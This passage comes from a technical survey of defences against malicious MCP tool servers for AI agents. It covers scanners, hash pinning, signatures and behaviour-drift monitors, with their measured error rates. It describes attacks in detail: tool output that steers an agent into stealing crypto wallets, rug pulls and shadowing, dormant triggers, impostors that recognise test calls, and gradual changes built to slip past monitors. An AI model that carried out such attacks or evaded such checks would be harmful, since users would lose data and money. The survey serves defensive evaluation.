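With Connor's results and the researchers' test set, this gives 98%. If only one server in 800 is malicious, it gives about 7%.

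Huang, Zhao and colleagues ran the four detectors on the 1,672 marketplace servers that they had not used as harmless examples:

| Detector | Servers flagged | Confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Connor | 9 | 2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 165 | 2 |
| MCP-Scan | 212 | 0 |
| MCPScan | 577 | 2 |

Three detectors found the same two malicious servers. One offered a PDF reader with hidden code that gave an outsider control of the machine. The other was disguised as a to-do list. Its listing tool returned text with an instruction for the agent to call a second tool, supposedly to diagnose an error. The second tool searched for cryptocurrency wallets and sent their contents away.

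A person could check Connor's nine alerts in an afternoon, but few users would work through 577. The researchers describe manual checks only for the servers that Connor flagged, so it may have missed other malicious ones.

The marketplace results also cast some doubt on the laboratory false-alarm rates. The 130 harmless servers were a random sample from the same pool of 1,802 servers. MCP-Scan flagged about 39% of that sample but only 13% of the remaining servers, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

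### Test calls as evidence

*FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common cause of false alarms. A scanner may report a leak when it finds placeholder text that looks like a password. FlowGuard instead calls the tool and looks for evidence that the suspected problem is real.

FlowGuard first analyses the server for signs of risk and explores the tool to narrow down which test inputs to try. It then writes test calls that fit the tool's input schema, since the server would probably reject any others. After each call, it decides whether the response proves the problem and uses the result to improve later calls. Hidden instructions in definitions and responses don't need this kind of proof, so FlowGuard looks for them by analysing the text.

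An and colleagues tested FlowGuard on 1,880 cases in five categories. They report F1 scores, which combine the detection rate *R* with precision *P*, the share of alerts that are correct:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

FlowGuard's F1 score was 0.879 for command injection, where an input makes the tool run an unintended command, and 0.942 for file access. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these scores alone, but they imply that precision and detection rate were both at least 78% for command injection and at least 89% for file access.

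FlowGuard reported 523 findings across 326 real servers, but a finding does not prove that a server is malicious. A tool that runs commands hidden in its input may have an honest but careless author, and a test call usually can't show whether the flaw is deliberate. A tool can also be malicious without having this flaw, such as a mail tool that copies messages to a stranger.

Before an agent first uses a tool, *MCPShield* (2026) tests it with mock calls built from its definition and rejects the tool if it deviates from its declared behavior.

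Test calls can have side effects. A trial of `send_mail` sends an email, and a trial of a payment tool may move money. *ProbeID* therefore limits test calls to tools that only read data or that run in a sandbox. A user can sandbox a local server but cannot control what a remote one does with a test message.

### When the verdict expires

An inspection applies only to the version inspected. A perfect scan of `postmark-mcp` 1.0.15 would have found nothing, and it would have given no warning when the publisher released 1.0.16. *MCP-DPT* (2026) notes that many hosts restart every registered server whenever the computer starts, without asking the user. Huang, Huang and colleagues recommend rescanning tools at regular intervals, which limits how long a changed tool can go unnoticed but leaves a gap between scans.

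Remote servers may change too quickly for a slow review. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports security tests of 414 live servers in July 2026. Of the servers the researchers had confirmed as genuine, 41.6% had disappeared by the next round of measurement, within three days. Some may only have moved or gone offline temporarily, but an inspection report on them would still have described something users could no longer reach.

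A tool judged safe on its own may also be unsafe when an agent can combine it with others. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), one tool reads a database and another posts updates to GitHub. The inspection policy rejects any tool that can both read sensitive data and send data out. Each tool does only one of these, so both pass, but an agent with both tools can read private records and publish them.

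### Why dormant tools pass a trial

A trial reveals only the behaviour that it triggers. Suppose each test call has a probability *q* of meeting a dormant tool's condition, independently of the others. The tool then passes *n* calls with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If one test invoice in a hundred is above £10,000, a mail tool that copies only those invoices has about a 61% chance of passing a 50-call trial. If the tool waits until 1 June to start copying and the trial takes place in March, the chance *q* that a test call triggers the copying is zero, so more calls during the trial won't expose it.

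Huang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Connor may miss malicious code that does not run during the trial. Connor also writes its test requests for one tool at a time, so it may never trigger an attack that needs a sequence of calls to several tools.

*TrustShiftProbe* (2026) similarly criticizes scanners that judge each interaction by itself. A server can behave well until the agent relies on it, then change gradually while each response still looks acceptable.

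Reading the code can reveal a condition that a trial never triggered, which is why Connor's code summaries list the conditions that control sensitive actions. Dana's company could use this approach if `send_mail` ran on her own machine and its code contained the condition. It would not help if the program fetched the condition from the internet after installation, or if the server ran on the publisher's computer.

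## Pinning and signing tool definitions

Pinning lets Dana's client detect changes to the definition of `send_mail` after she has accepted it. The client stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the accepted definition, and flags any later definition whose hash differs.

### How a client detects a changed definition

1. The client puts the definition in a standard form, because a server may send the same fields in a different order or with different spacing. Assay's *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, a format for signing MCP tools, uses the internet standard RFC 8785. This sorts the field names, removes spaces between elements and writes numbers in one fixed way. It leaves the wording untouched, so replacing a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet still changes the result.
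2. The client computes a hash of the standard form. The common function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result.
3. The client stores the hash with the server's identity and the tool's name.
4. When it receives the definition again, it repeats the first two steps and compares the hashes.
5. If they differ, it blocks the tool or asks the user to approve it again.

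If *D*₀ is the accepted definition, *D*ₜ the one received at time *t*, *C* the standard form and *H* the hash function, the client raises an alarm when

*H*(*C*(*D*ₜ)) ≠ *H*(*C*(*D*₀)).

For Dana's mail tool, the standard form begins with `{"description":"Sends an email to one recipient."`, followed by the input schema and the name. The hashes below are invented and cut to eight digits:

| Date | What changes | Hash of the definition | Result |
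|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Nothing yet | 7c1e90b4 | Dana approves, and the client stores the hash |
| April | The company adds an argument for copying in others | 2ab85f13 | The hashes differ, Dana approves, and the client stores the new one |
| May, first possibility | An attacker adds the sentence "Include the customer's account history." | d950c76e | The hashes differ, and the client blocks the tool |
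| May, second possibility | An attacker changes only the server's code, which now copies each message to a stranger | 2ab85f13 | The hashes match, and Dana gets no warning |

Adding a single space to a tool definition changes its hash as completely as adding a sentence does, so the hash can't show what changed. To show Dana the change, the client also has to keep the full text.

Changing a tool's code does not change the hash, because the client never receives the code. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) tested this kind of attack against several rules for when a tool needs re-approval, including pinning, and the attack succeeded against all of them. *ProbeID* also reports a tool whose behaviour drifted while its version pin stayed the same.

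Users of a local server can pin the program too. In *Pin your MCP server versions*, Chi recommends naming an exact package version in the client's configuration or, for a server distributed as a container image, the image's hash. Pinning `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would have protected its users.

### What the hash has to cover

A pin protects only the fields included in the hash. Ameur and colleagues found that MCP-Scan 0.4.2 hashed only a tool's description, so it gave no warning when the input schema changed. In jkelly-dev1's personal project, *hardened-mcp-server*, pinning the text shown in the approval dialog caught one of eight changes. Although this test was small and home-made, the reason for the result is general. The model reads fields that the user may never see.

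Schema changes can matter even when nobody hides an instruction in them. Ameur and colleagues give the example of Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands. Between versions 0.1.34 and 0.1.35, its command tool gained an argument that selects the command interpreter. A company might have written its safety rules for one interpreter, and the agent could now choose another.

Hashing the whole tool list at once works badly with MCP because a long list arrives in pages. According to Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, a client may store each page separately, with no guarantee that all the pages come from the same version of the list. Hashing each tool separately avoids this problem, but the client then needs a rule for tools with no stored hash, since an attacker can put a hostile description in a new tool and leave the approved ones unchanged.

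### The cost of a strict pin

Ameur and colleagues measured how often pinning would interrupt users. They installed 604 releases of 39 public server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared successive releases. A client that pinned the whole definition would have asked for 2,004 renewed approvals, 807 of them for changes to only a description or title. Updates to popular third-party servers would have caused about eight requests each, while the official reference servers would have caused about one request per three updates. One person would use only a few of these packages and so see fewer requests in total, but eight requests for a single update are enough to encourage careless approval.

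The researchers propose asking for approval only when the new input schema lets the agent send something that the old one did not. This would have required 645 approvals. The number is lower partly because the rule ignores descriptions, so it would have missed the rewritten description in the WhatsApp demonstration. A client that also asked about every changed description or title would have made at least about 1,450 requests.

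The narrower rule is also harder to get right. In a test with 330 changes that widened what an agent could send, an earlier version of the rule silently accepted 27. Ameur and colleagues have fixed this, but a plain hash comparison never had the problem.

### Trust on first use

Pinning requires a reference version of the tool definition. Under trust on first use, this is the first version the client receives. This method requires no contact with the publisher and no central authority, and it works well if the first version was clean. For example, the server in Fogel's *Deadbugz* report sent harmless descriptions until the third tool call, so a client that had pinned them would have detected the change.

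If the tool was malicious from the first listing, the attacker's definition is the reference, and the client would raise an alarm only if that definition later changed, even if the change removed the malicious text. A later approval can create the same problem. If Dana accepts the poisoned description in May, it replaces the April version as the reference and the warnings stop.

MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record for software that manages MCP servers, rejects automatic pinning on first sight as a security risk and requires an administrator to approve each new hash. Approval helps only if the administrator first inspects the definition, using the methods in the previous section and subject to their error rates.

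A shared reference adds some protection. The command-line program mcpseal starts each server in a client's configuration, hashes its tool definitions and writes the hashes to a file that a team can keep with its code. If a server later sends one team member different definitions, the comparison fails, even if that person has never used the server. But if the server was already sending everyone poisoned definitions when the first person ran the program, the whole team inherits a poisoned reference.

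### What a signature adds

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and signs the definition with it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the definition and that the text has not changed since.

Unlike a pin, a signature can help the first time a tool is used. A name squatter can copy every word of a legitimate definition but cannot sign it with the legitimate publisher's key. Signatures also protect tool lists that pass through a shared cache, because the cache's operator cannot alter a signed list unnoticed.

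Both benefits require the client to check the signature against the expected publisher's key. Anyone can create a key pair, so a client that accepts any valid signature confirms only that somebody signed the text. The real Postmark said it had never published its server on npm, so a user of `postmark-mcp` might have had no genuine key to compare with the impostor's.

#### ETDI

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, combined signatures with pinning in a proposed extension to MCP. It works as follows:

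1. The publisher puts the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions in one definition and signs it.
2. The client checks the signature against the publisher's public key, which may come with the host application or from a trusted registry. It can hide a tool that fails the check, warn the user or block the tool.
3. The client looks up the version that the user approved. If the new definition has a higher version number, it asks for approval again.
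4. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, the client logs tampering and asks the user whether to continue.
5. After approval, it stores the version number, hash and permissions.

The fourth step is surprisingly lenient. ETDI requires a new version number for every change, so a cautious client could refuse a definition that changed without one. The design also does not settle what to do when a server offers an older version than the approved one. It should, because an attacker could bring back an old definition that has a known weakness but still carries a valid signature.

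An optional part of ETDI uses OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access to an account. An identity provider, a service that verifies identities, issues a signed token that links the tool to a particular version and set of permissions. The provider can revoke the token if something goes wrong. Bhatt and colleagues also suggest a policy engine that allows or refuses each call based on circumstances such as the user, the time and the file involved.

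The signature does not cover everything a tool does, as the ETDI paper's own example of a rug pull shows. A tool for changing the desktop wallpaper starts searching the user's documents for financial terms and uploading them, while its publisher keeps the version number at 1.0. ETDI allows a definition to include a hash of the tool's interface contract, the formal description of the requests its server accepts, so that a change to the contract would require a new version. But the publisher can add the document search without changing the contract, and the old definition and signature stay valid. Stopping the upload would require another control, such as a host that enforces the tool's declared permissions.

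Bhatt and colleagues built a modified version of the Python development kit to show that the scheme is feasible. They report no measurements of attacks stopped, delays or requests to users, so the evidence for ETDI is an argument from its design.

#### Attested server admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes signing a statement about the server instead of signing its tool definitions. The statement names the server, its publisher and its clearance, which is the highest level of sensitive data the server may handle. It may also list the web hosts where it is valid. The host application checks the signature against a fixed set of trusted keys, checks that the signer may vouch for that clearance, and compares the clearance with the level the task requires.

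Even on an admitted server, the agent may use only the tools the operator has listed, and the host refuses calls to any other tool before it contacts the server. The host repeats the clearance check at each call and records its decisions in a log designed to reveal later edits. Metere developed the system to connect an agent to Google's Gmail server, where the agent should be able to search messages and write drafts but not delete the mailbox. Google publishes no such statement for its server, so the system uses the operator's own signed configuration instead.

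In Metere's tests, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list, and the host refused all of them. It also refused 14,378 forged statements. The large number of attempts adds little evidence, because the host accepts only exact matches and the model had no trusted key to sign forgeries with. The smaller hand-designed tests were more informative because they exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which did not check whether a valid statement came from a host it covered.

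None of the tests changed a tool after approval. If a server rewrites the description of `send_mail`, the server's identity and clearance and the tool's name stay the same, so the host lets the call through. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor, which would use the first definition it receives after admission as its reference. This is still trust on first use, though with better evidence of who runs the server.

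#### Malicious publishers and stolen keys

A valid signature shows that a definition has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it, but not that the tool is safe. A malicious publisher can sign a poisoned description as easily as a harmless one. For example, the publisher of `postmark-mcp` could have signed every release with the same key, including the one that copied users' email.

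Someone who steals an honest publisher's key can do the same under the publisher's name. A pin still helps, because the hash changes no matter who signed the new text. But the user then sees an update with a valid signature from a publisher they trust, and may be more willing to approve it.

The usual remedy is to revoke the stolen key, but this works only if the publisher discovers the theft and clients learn of it. Metere's design gives keys expiry dates but has no way yet to revoke one early. Keeping keys in protected hardware reduces the risk of theft but doesn't eliminate it. The Agentic AI Foundation cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted keys from fully patched secure processors using equipment costing under $1,000, though the attacker needed physical access to the machine.

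### When to check again

A client can compare definitions with their stored hashes when a session starts, whenever it receives a tool list, or just before each call. In this comparison, the third schedule fetches the list again but checks only the tool that is about to run:

| Change | Check at session start | Check at every listing | Check before every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description changes between sessions | Caught | Caught | Caught only if the agent calls that tool |
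| A description changes during a session, and the client fetches the list again | Missed | Caught before the model reads it | Caught only if the agent calls that tool |
| A tool with a different definition replaces the original after the last listing | Missed | Missed until the next listing | Caught |
| The implementation changes and the definition stays the same | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A client that checks a tool's definition only before calling that tool misses what Invariant Labs called shadowing, where a poisoned tool's definition changes how the agent uses a trusted tool and the agent never calls the poisoned one. The client would check the trusted mail tool, find its definition unchanged and send the message. To prevent this, the client has to check every definition at every listing, before the model reads it.

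A client that checks tool definitions only at the start of a session can partly protect against later changes by giving the model the same approved list throughout. The adapter described in *tool definition pinning* keeps the client's list fixed in this way. New descriptions then can't reach the model in the middle of a task, though the server can still run different code behind the old ones.

In MCP, checking a tool's definition again before each call adds little protection against a dishonest server, which can return the approved definition and then run something else. The check is more useful in WebMCP, where the browser holds the table that links tool names to functions. The client would still have to confirm that the function or its registration is unchanged, since a replacement can copy the original's definition. Origin binding is one attempt to do this.

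MCP's caching rules also affect when a client checks tool definitions. To check the server's current definitions before a call, a client has to ignore its stored copy and request the list again, even if the freshness period has not ended. MCP allows this when the client has reason to suspect a change, but discourages routine polling. The check takes little computing time. A local program that Ameur and colleagues placed between client and server added about a millisecond per listing. With a remote server, the client also has to wait for the reply.

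### Adoption by late 2026

The MCP specification does not require pinning or signatures. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists what is new in the July revision, has no entry on hashing or signing tool definitions. One proposal, SEP-1766, would have servers publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool, but it was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar. Another, SEP-1763, would define standard points at which software can inspect or block MCP traffic, but WorkOS reported in August that it was still a draft.

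*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), written outside the protocol's own process, proposes signing the full tool definition and each message. Sharif revised it in August, but it remains an internet draft, which anyone may submit.

Clients had not filled the gap either. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients, development kits and scanners as of 30 September 2026, running four of them against a server that widened a tool's input schema during a session. They found no product that asked for approval again:

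| Product | What Ameur and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| MCP development kits for TypeScript and Python | Sent the widened call without comparing definitions |
| Vercel AI SDK | Silent by default, with an optional check that reports any change |
| VS Code | Links approvals to the tool's name, so they survive a change |
| Claude Code | Fetches the list again after a change and matches its rules to tool names |
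| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation does not cover changed definitions |
| MCP-Scan | Hashed the description only, and later dropped pinning |

The researchers ran the development kits and MCP-Scan and read the source code of VS Code. Their evidence for the two Claude products and Cursor is weaker because it comes from documentation, which may not match what the programs do.

Many applications also lack an approval step that a changed hash could trigger. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that 16 of 25 applications let calls to destructive tools, such as those that delete data, proceed without approval. These applications could still block a changed tool, but they would need a new dialog to ask the user about the change.

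Pinning has spread mainly through separate programs such as mcpseal and through companies' own development processes. DataStax checks its pinned tool definitions in an automated test. When a developer changes a definition on purpose, the new hash appears in the code review, where a colleague can see which tool changed.

There is less evidence about registries. Ameur and colleagues did not survey any, and Li and Gao's finding that registries did not vet descriptions dates from 2025. Metere writes that public servers publish no signed admission statements because there is no common standard for them.

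## Comparing a tool's behaviour with its earlier behaviour

Pinning a tool's definition gives no warning when only the server's code changes, and sometimes that code can change without any change to the installed package. Shen and colleagues describe a server that loads its main functions from an outside host, whose owner can replace them at any time. A client can still compare what the tool does now with what it did before.

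*ProbeID* sends test calls to a tool at admission, stores the answers, and repeats the calls later to compare the answers. SHIELD, the defence presented in *TrustShiftProbe*, instead learns what is normal from the answers a tool gives during ordinary work.

### Repeating the same test calls

Since test calls to `send_mail` would send real messages, suppose Dana's assistant also uses an invented tool called `add_vat`, which takes a net price and a tax rate and returns the total. A client using ProbeID would check it in five steps:

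1. At admission, the client generates test calls that fit the tool's input schema, including extreme values and the permitted options. It sends them and stores the answers as the reference.
2. Before the agent uses the tool, the client draws a secret random sample of the stored calls and sends them again. If several servers offer a matching tool, each one gets the same calls.
3. The client removes fields that normally change on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers. It also sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals to six places.
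4. It measures how far each answer is from the stored one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the average.
5. It accepts the tool closest to the reference. It abstains if even that tool is too far away, or if two tools are about equally close.

When the client abstains, the application can ask the user or choose by description instead.

For an answer made up of simple fields, the distance is the share of fields that differ. Suppose `add_vat` returns the net price, the tax, the total, the currency and a request number. The client drops the request number, which leaves four fields. If a new version gets only the total wrong, the distance is 1/4, whether the total is off by a penny or a thousand pounds.

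The client also compares whether the call succeeded and, where it can observe this, what data the call changed. It combines the three distances so that a difference in any of them counts:

*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*_output)(1 − *d*_status)(1 − *d*_state).

The third step can miss an attack because it removes twelve listed fields, including `date` and `id`. If an attacker changed only a payment date stored in a field called `date`, the distance would stay at zero. Removing the fields helps only when they add noise to the answers. On clean data, the researchers identified the genuine tool slightly more often when they kept the fields, in 97.4% of cases instead of 95.2%.

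ProbeID's main benchmark uses recorded answers from real web services and places each genuine tool among up to eight impostors with identical descriptions. With eight impostors, ProbeID picked the genuine tool in 95.6% of cases. Methods that choose by description did so in about 11%, the same as guessing at random among nine tools. In every case that ProbeID got wrong, at least one impostor had given the same answers as the genuine tool to all the available test calls.

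### How many test calls it takes

*ProbeID* gives a number of test calls that is enough to pick the right tool with a chosen level of confidence:

*m* > (2/γ²) ln(2(*n* + *k*)/δ).

- *m* is the number of test calls sent to each candidate.
- *n* is the number of tools in the registry and *k* the number of impostors added to it, so *n* + *k* is the largest possible number of candidates.
- γ, the margin, is the least amount by which a wrong tool's expected distance from the reference exceeds the genuine tool's.
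- δ is the acceptable probability of picking a wrong tool.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If each measurement lies between 0 and 1, the average of *m* independent measurements differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2*m*ε²). The client picks correctly if every candidate's average is off by less than half the margin γ. Setting ε to γ/2 and adding up the probabilities for all *n* + *k* candidates limits the chance of a wrong pick to 2(*n* + *k*)e^(−*m*γ²/2), and the bound on *m* keeps this below δ.

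With δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of test calls per candidate:

| Margin γ | 1 candidate | 9 candidates | 18 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 48 | 53 |
| 0.25 | 119 | 189 | 211 |
| 0.1 | 738 | 1,178 | 1,316 |

Doubling the number of candidates from nine to eighteen increases the calls per candidate by only about a tenth. Small changes in behaviour take many more calls to detect, because the number of calls grows with the square of 1/γ. The table lists calls per candidate, so testing nine candidates at 48 calls each takes 432 calls in total.

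The bound assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates. This makes sense for name squatting, but after a rug pull only the replacement is available under the tool's name. With one candidate, the client has nothing to rank and can only check whether the distance is below a threshold. *ProbeID* sets the threshold at the tool's normal variation between identical calls plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2*m*)). The column for one candidate shows how many calls this check needs to refuse a replacement with 95% probability.

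With 512 test calls, the allowance on top of normal variation is 0.06. With seven calls it is 0.51, so a replacement could get half of every answer wrong and still pass. With one call it is above 1, so the client would accept any replacement.

Nobody knows what margin a future attack will have, so a client can use the formula to calculate the smallest change it can expect to detect with a given number of calls. A tool that passes may still have changed by less than that.

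#### Graded and exact comparison

A client could count an answer as wrong if any part of it differs. For the faulty `add_vat`, this would raise the margin from 0.25 to 1 and cut the calls needed among nine candidates from 189 to 12. In the researchers' tests, exact comparison needed far fewer calls for tools that always give the same answer to the same question.

Exact comparison fails when answers contain harmless variation that the client doesn't know to remove. The researchers added ten changing fields whose names weren't on the removal list and offered four impostors alongside each genuine tool. Exact comparison found the genuine tool in 8.3% of cases, worse than guessing, while the graded distance found it in 95.0%.

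#### Keeping the test calls secret

An impostor's chance of passing shrinks with every random test call, as a dormant tool's does in a trial. An impostor that answers 90% of calls correctly has about a 19% chance of passing 16 calls. But if its author knows which calls to expect, the impostor can answer those correctly and misbehave on all others. When the researchers used a fixed set of test calls that the impostor could recognise, the client could never tell the two tools apart, however many calls it sent.

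Test calls also become less secret with use. In the agent test described below, the client sends its entire stored set at every check, so a server that keeps a log could record the whole set at the first check. *ProbeID* states that its guarantees don't cover an attacker who observes the test calls and adapts.

### What the check did for an agent

The researchers then tested whether the check stops wrong values from reaching an agent. They used 16 tasks from the benchmark MCP-Bench that involve mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. For each server, they built a replacement with the same tool definitions, but some of its tools gave wrong answers. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

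The researchers also sent each of the agent's calls to the genuine server and compared the results to find the wrong answers. They called a task tainted if the agent received at least one wrong value.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted calls | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tainted tasks | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
| Task success | 100% | 100% |

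The check refused no calls to genuine servers. The number of tainted tasks was the same in all three runs of each version. Still, more than half the tasks remained tainted, which is a modest result for a method that had a clean reference and up to 512 test calls per tool.

The benchmark counted every task as a success, even when values were corrupted. An agent can finish its report as smoothly with a wrong body mass index as with the right one. Dana would also struggle to notice a wrong total from `add_vat`, because the invoice would look normal.

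All 20 remaining corrupted calls came from two tools whose changed behaviour no test call had triggered. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the user has stored under a name. The test calls used made-up names, so the genuine tool and its replacement both returned a message that the matrix did not exist. The other converts a batch of measurements in a single call. Its input schema is so deeply nested that the generator produced only seven different test calls, and none used a type of conversion that the replacement got wrong.

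Both tools had a distance of exactly zero, so repeating the same calls more often would not have helped. The weakness is in generating tests from the schema alone. A person who knew what the tools were for could have written a better test in minutes, for example by storing a matrix first.

ProbeID also sent 126,428 test calls while the agent made 1,323 of its own. With exact comparison and at most 32 test calls per check, the total fell to 8,412, with 22 corrupted calls and eight tainted tasks. A difference of one task between single runs means little, but the reduction in test calls is large. Recording the reference took another 76,174 calls, and exact comparison needed the same number again to measure normal variation.

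#### Tools with memory and side effects

A tool that stores data may give a different answer each time, even when it is working properly. In one experiment, a genuine counter that goes up by one on every call failed to match its own reference in all 30 trials when tested in a continuing session. Starting a fresh copy for each round of tests solved the problem. The publisher of a remote server would have to offer such a copy, and the client would have to trust that it behaves like the real one.

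The comparison also covers only what the client can observe, so it would miss a blind copy like the one in `postmark-mcp`.

### Honest tools that change

A behaviour check is practical only if benign tools stay reasonably stable. Measuring that stability requires calling the tools, because registry records reveal little about it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 servers, but it could not measure changes in what the tools did because the registry keeps no version history of tool definitions.

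The researchers behind *ProbeID* did this on a small scale. They recorded answers from 59 tools on 16 published servers, fixed the server versions, and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation:

- Three weather tools gave different answers because the weather or the forecast had changed.
- A tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation drifted steadily. Its distance from the reference was 0.10 after a day and reached 1.00, the maximum, by day 55. The researchers traced this to the online service behind the tool but did not find the cause.
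- Three tools changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. The servers accept a range of versions of a library that checks inputs, and the wording of its error messages had changed.

The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of these cases. Even so, about one tool in eight had changed within three months. If malicious changes are much rarer than that, most alarms from a sensitive behaviour check will be false.

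A less sensitive check raises fewer alarms but also misses more. In the final round, exact comparison with at most 32 test calls would have refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the other four had only one recorded test call each, too few for the check to refuse a tool.

A separate experiment on 38 tools shows the same trade-off under controlled conditions. The researchers set the rules and the types of replacement before recording any answers. Among 22 tools on local servers, the graded check refused every replacement that changed all its answers, but it accepted 14 of the 22 that changed answers on only one input in twenty. A stricter version, which the researchers added after seeing these results, also caught the rarer changes, but it refused every legitimate update that altered an answer, including those that only reworded error messages.

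The method detects that a tool has changed, but as with pinning, someone still has to decide whether the change is acceptable and record a new reference if it is.

### Servers that behave well at first

*TrustShiftProbe* studies staged trust attacks, in which a server answers honestly at first and later starts altering its answers. The server returns the honest answer *r*ₜ to call number *t* while *t* < *N*, and an altered answer once *t* ≥ *N*. The researchers call *N* the trust horizon. The switch depends only on the number of calls, so the wording of the user's request doesn't affect it.

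The attacker could be a publisher who planned this from the start or someone who took over an honest server. The definitions stay the same throughout. The researchers divide the altered answers into three kinds:

- **Structural violation:** the answer lacks something the agent needs. A search may return an empty list, or a customer record may arrive without the note that marks it as confidential.
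- **Semantic corruption:** the answer has the right form but false content. "In stock" may become "out of stock", a share price may belong to a different company, or numbers may creep away from the truth over several calls.
- **Scope expansion:** the answer tries to make the agent use its other access, for example to collect login keys.

The benchmark has 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and code repository management, with up to 15 tool calls per session. An attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer relied on the altered result. The researchers left out sessions in which the agent never received an altered result.

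| Agent's model | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.2% | 40.7% |
| o4-mini | 69.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.9% | 48.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 41.0% |
| All six | 69.5% | 42.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did badly here, although attacks succeeded against it only 1.5% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tools. It probably did better in those tests because a poisoned description usually contains an instruction that looks out of place, whereas a false share price looks like any other. The results for scope expansion support this explanation, since those attacks do ask the agent to do something suspicious and succeeded far less often than most of the others.

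The researchers conclude that the honest phase makes the agent less likely to question later false answers. Their data don't establish this, because they report no comparison with a server that gives false answers from the first call. An agent with no other source for a share price might accept a false one just as readily on the first call.

### Learning what is normal from live traffic

SHIELD sits between the agent and the server and builds a record of the server's answers during the honest phase. It then checks later answers in up to three stages:

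1. A quick scan looks for missing content, such as an empty list where earlier lists had entries, or a field that has lost its usual value. It also looks for field names on a list of warning signs.
2. A statistical check looks for added or missing fields, unusual numbers of records, irregular times, and values far outside the earlier range. It measures "far" in multiples of the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the earlier values.
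3. A language model compares the answer with an earlier example, the agent's task and the item the agent asked about.

If a stage raises a serious enough flag, SHIELD blocks the answer and sends the agent an error message. The main results rely on flags from the scan and the statistical check, neither of which uses a language model. SHIELD does not require the correct answer, so it can be used outside a laboratory.

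How well it works depends on the attack. The rates in this table are simple averages of the six agents' results, so they differ slightly from pooled figures:

| Attack | Kind | No defence | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server returns nothing useful | Structural | 99% | 99% |
| Access restrictions missing after a faked authorisation failure | Structural | 94% | 37% |
| Safety or privacy notes missing | Structural | 91% | 42% |
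| Answer cut short by a compromised dependency | Structural | 53% | 37% |
| Genuine data about the wrong item | Semantic | 91% | 74% |
| Meaning reversed | Semantic | 88% | 39% |
| Gradual drift | Semantic | 77% | 40% |
| Secrets collected in small pieces | Scope | 24% | 12% |
| Sudden attempt to reach secrets | Scope | 9% | 7% |

Genuine data about the wrong item is hard to catch because every field is plausible. If Dana's assistant asks for one customer's balance and receives another's, the number may fall within the usual range.

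SHIELD also cut the success rate much more in finance (from 73.8% to 28.9%) than in repository management (from 70.0% to 64.7%), where answers are long and vary a great deal. *ProbeID* found a similar effect with its graded distance, because one wrong field in a very large answer barely changes the average.

#### False alarms during a session

SHIELD raises a false alarm on 7.7% of harmless answers, a rate *TrustShiftProbe* describes as low. But an agent may receive many harmless answers in a session. If false alarms were independent, a session with 15 harmless answers would have about a 70% chance of at least one. Each false alarm withholds a correct answer from the agent, so users might soon want to switch the monitor off.

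The detection results may also somewhat overstate how well SHIELD works. The researchers acknowledge that they had their own attack types in mind when they listed the warning signs, and an attacker could use a method that produces none of them. They did remove an error marker that their test program added to failed calls, because the marker would have let SHIELD detect the benchmark instead of the attack.

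### When the server stops answering

SHIELD made almost no difference when a server returned empty results or let calls time out. It can detect that a server which used to send full lists now sends empty ones, but it can't supply the missing data, which exist only on the server. The agent can't complete the task whether SHIELD passes on the empty answer or blocks it, so the benchmark counts the attack as a success.

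The alarm is still useful. Suppose Dana's assistant asks a tool for a customer's unpaid invoices and receives an empty list. She might conclude that the customer owes nothing, unless a warning shows that the answer is unreliable and which server sent it. The alarm also lets the agent stop at once, when it might otherwise repeat the call until it runs out of time or money.

To prevent the loss itself, Dana's company would need another source for the same data, such as a second server or its own backup.

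### A fixed reference or a learned one

Each approach has advantages that the other lacks:

| | Recorded at admission | Learned in use |
|---|---|---|
| What the client compares | Answers to the same test calls | Answers to whatever the agent asks |
| Extra calls to the tool | Up to several hundred per check | None |
| Tools that change data | Need a safe copy for testing | The monitor can watch normal calls |
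| A server that recognises test calls | Can pass by answering them honestly | Gains nothing, because the monitor checks the answers the agent uses |
| Legitimate changes in live data | Look like drift until someone records a new reference | Become part of normal behaviour if the monitor keeps learning |

A patient attacker can also exploit the case in the last row. A monitor that accepts gradual change because honest tools change gradually may also accept a malicious change made at the same pace.

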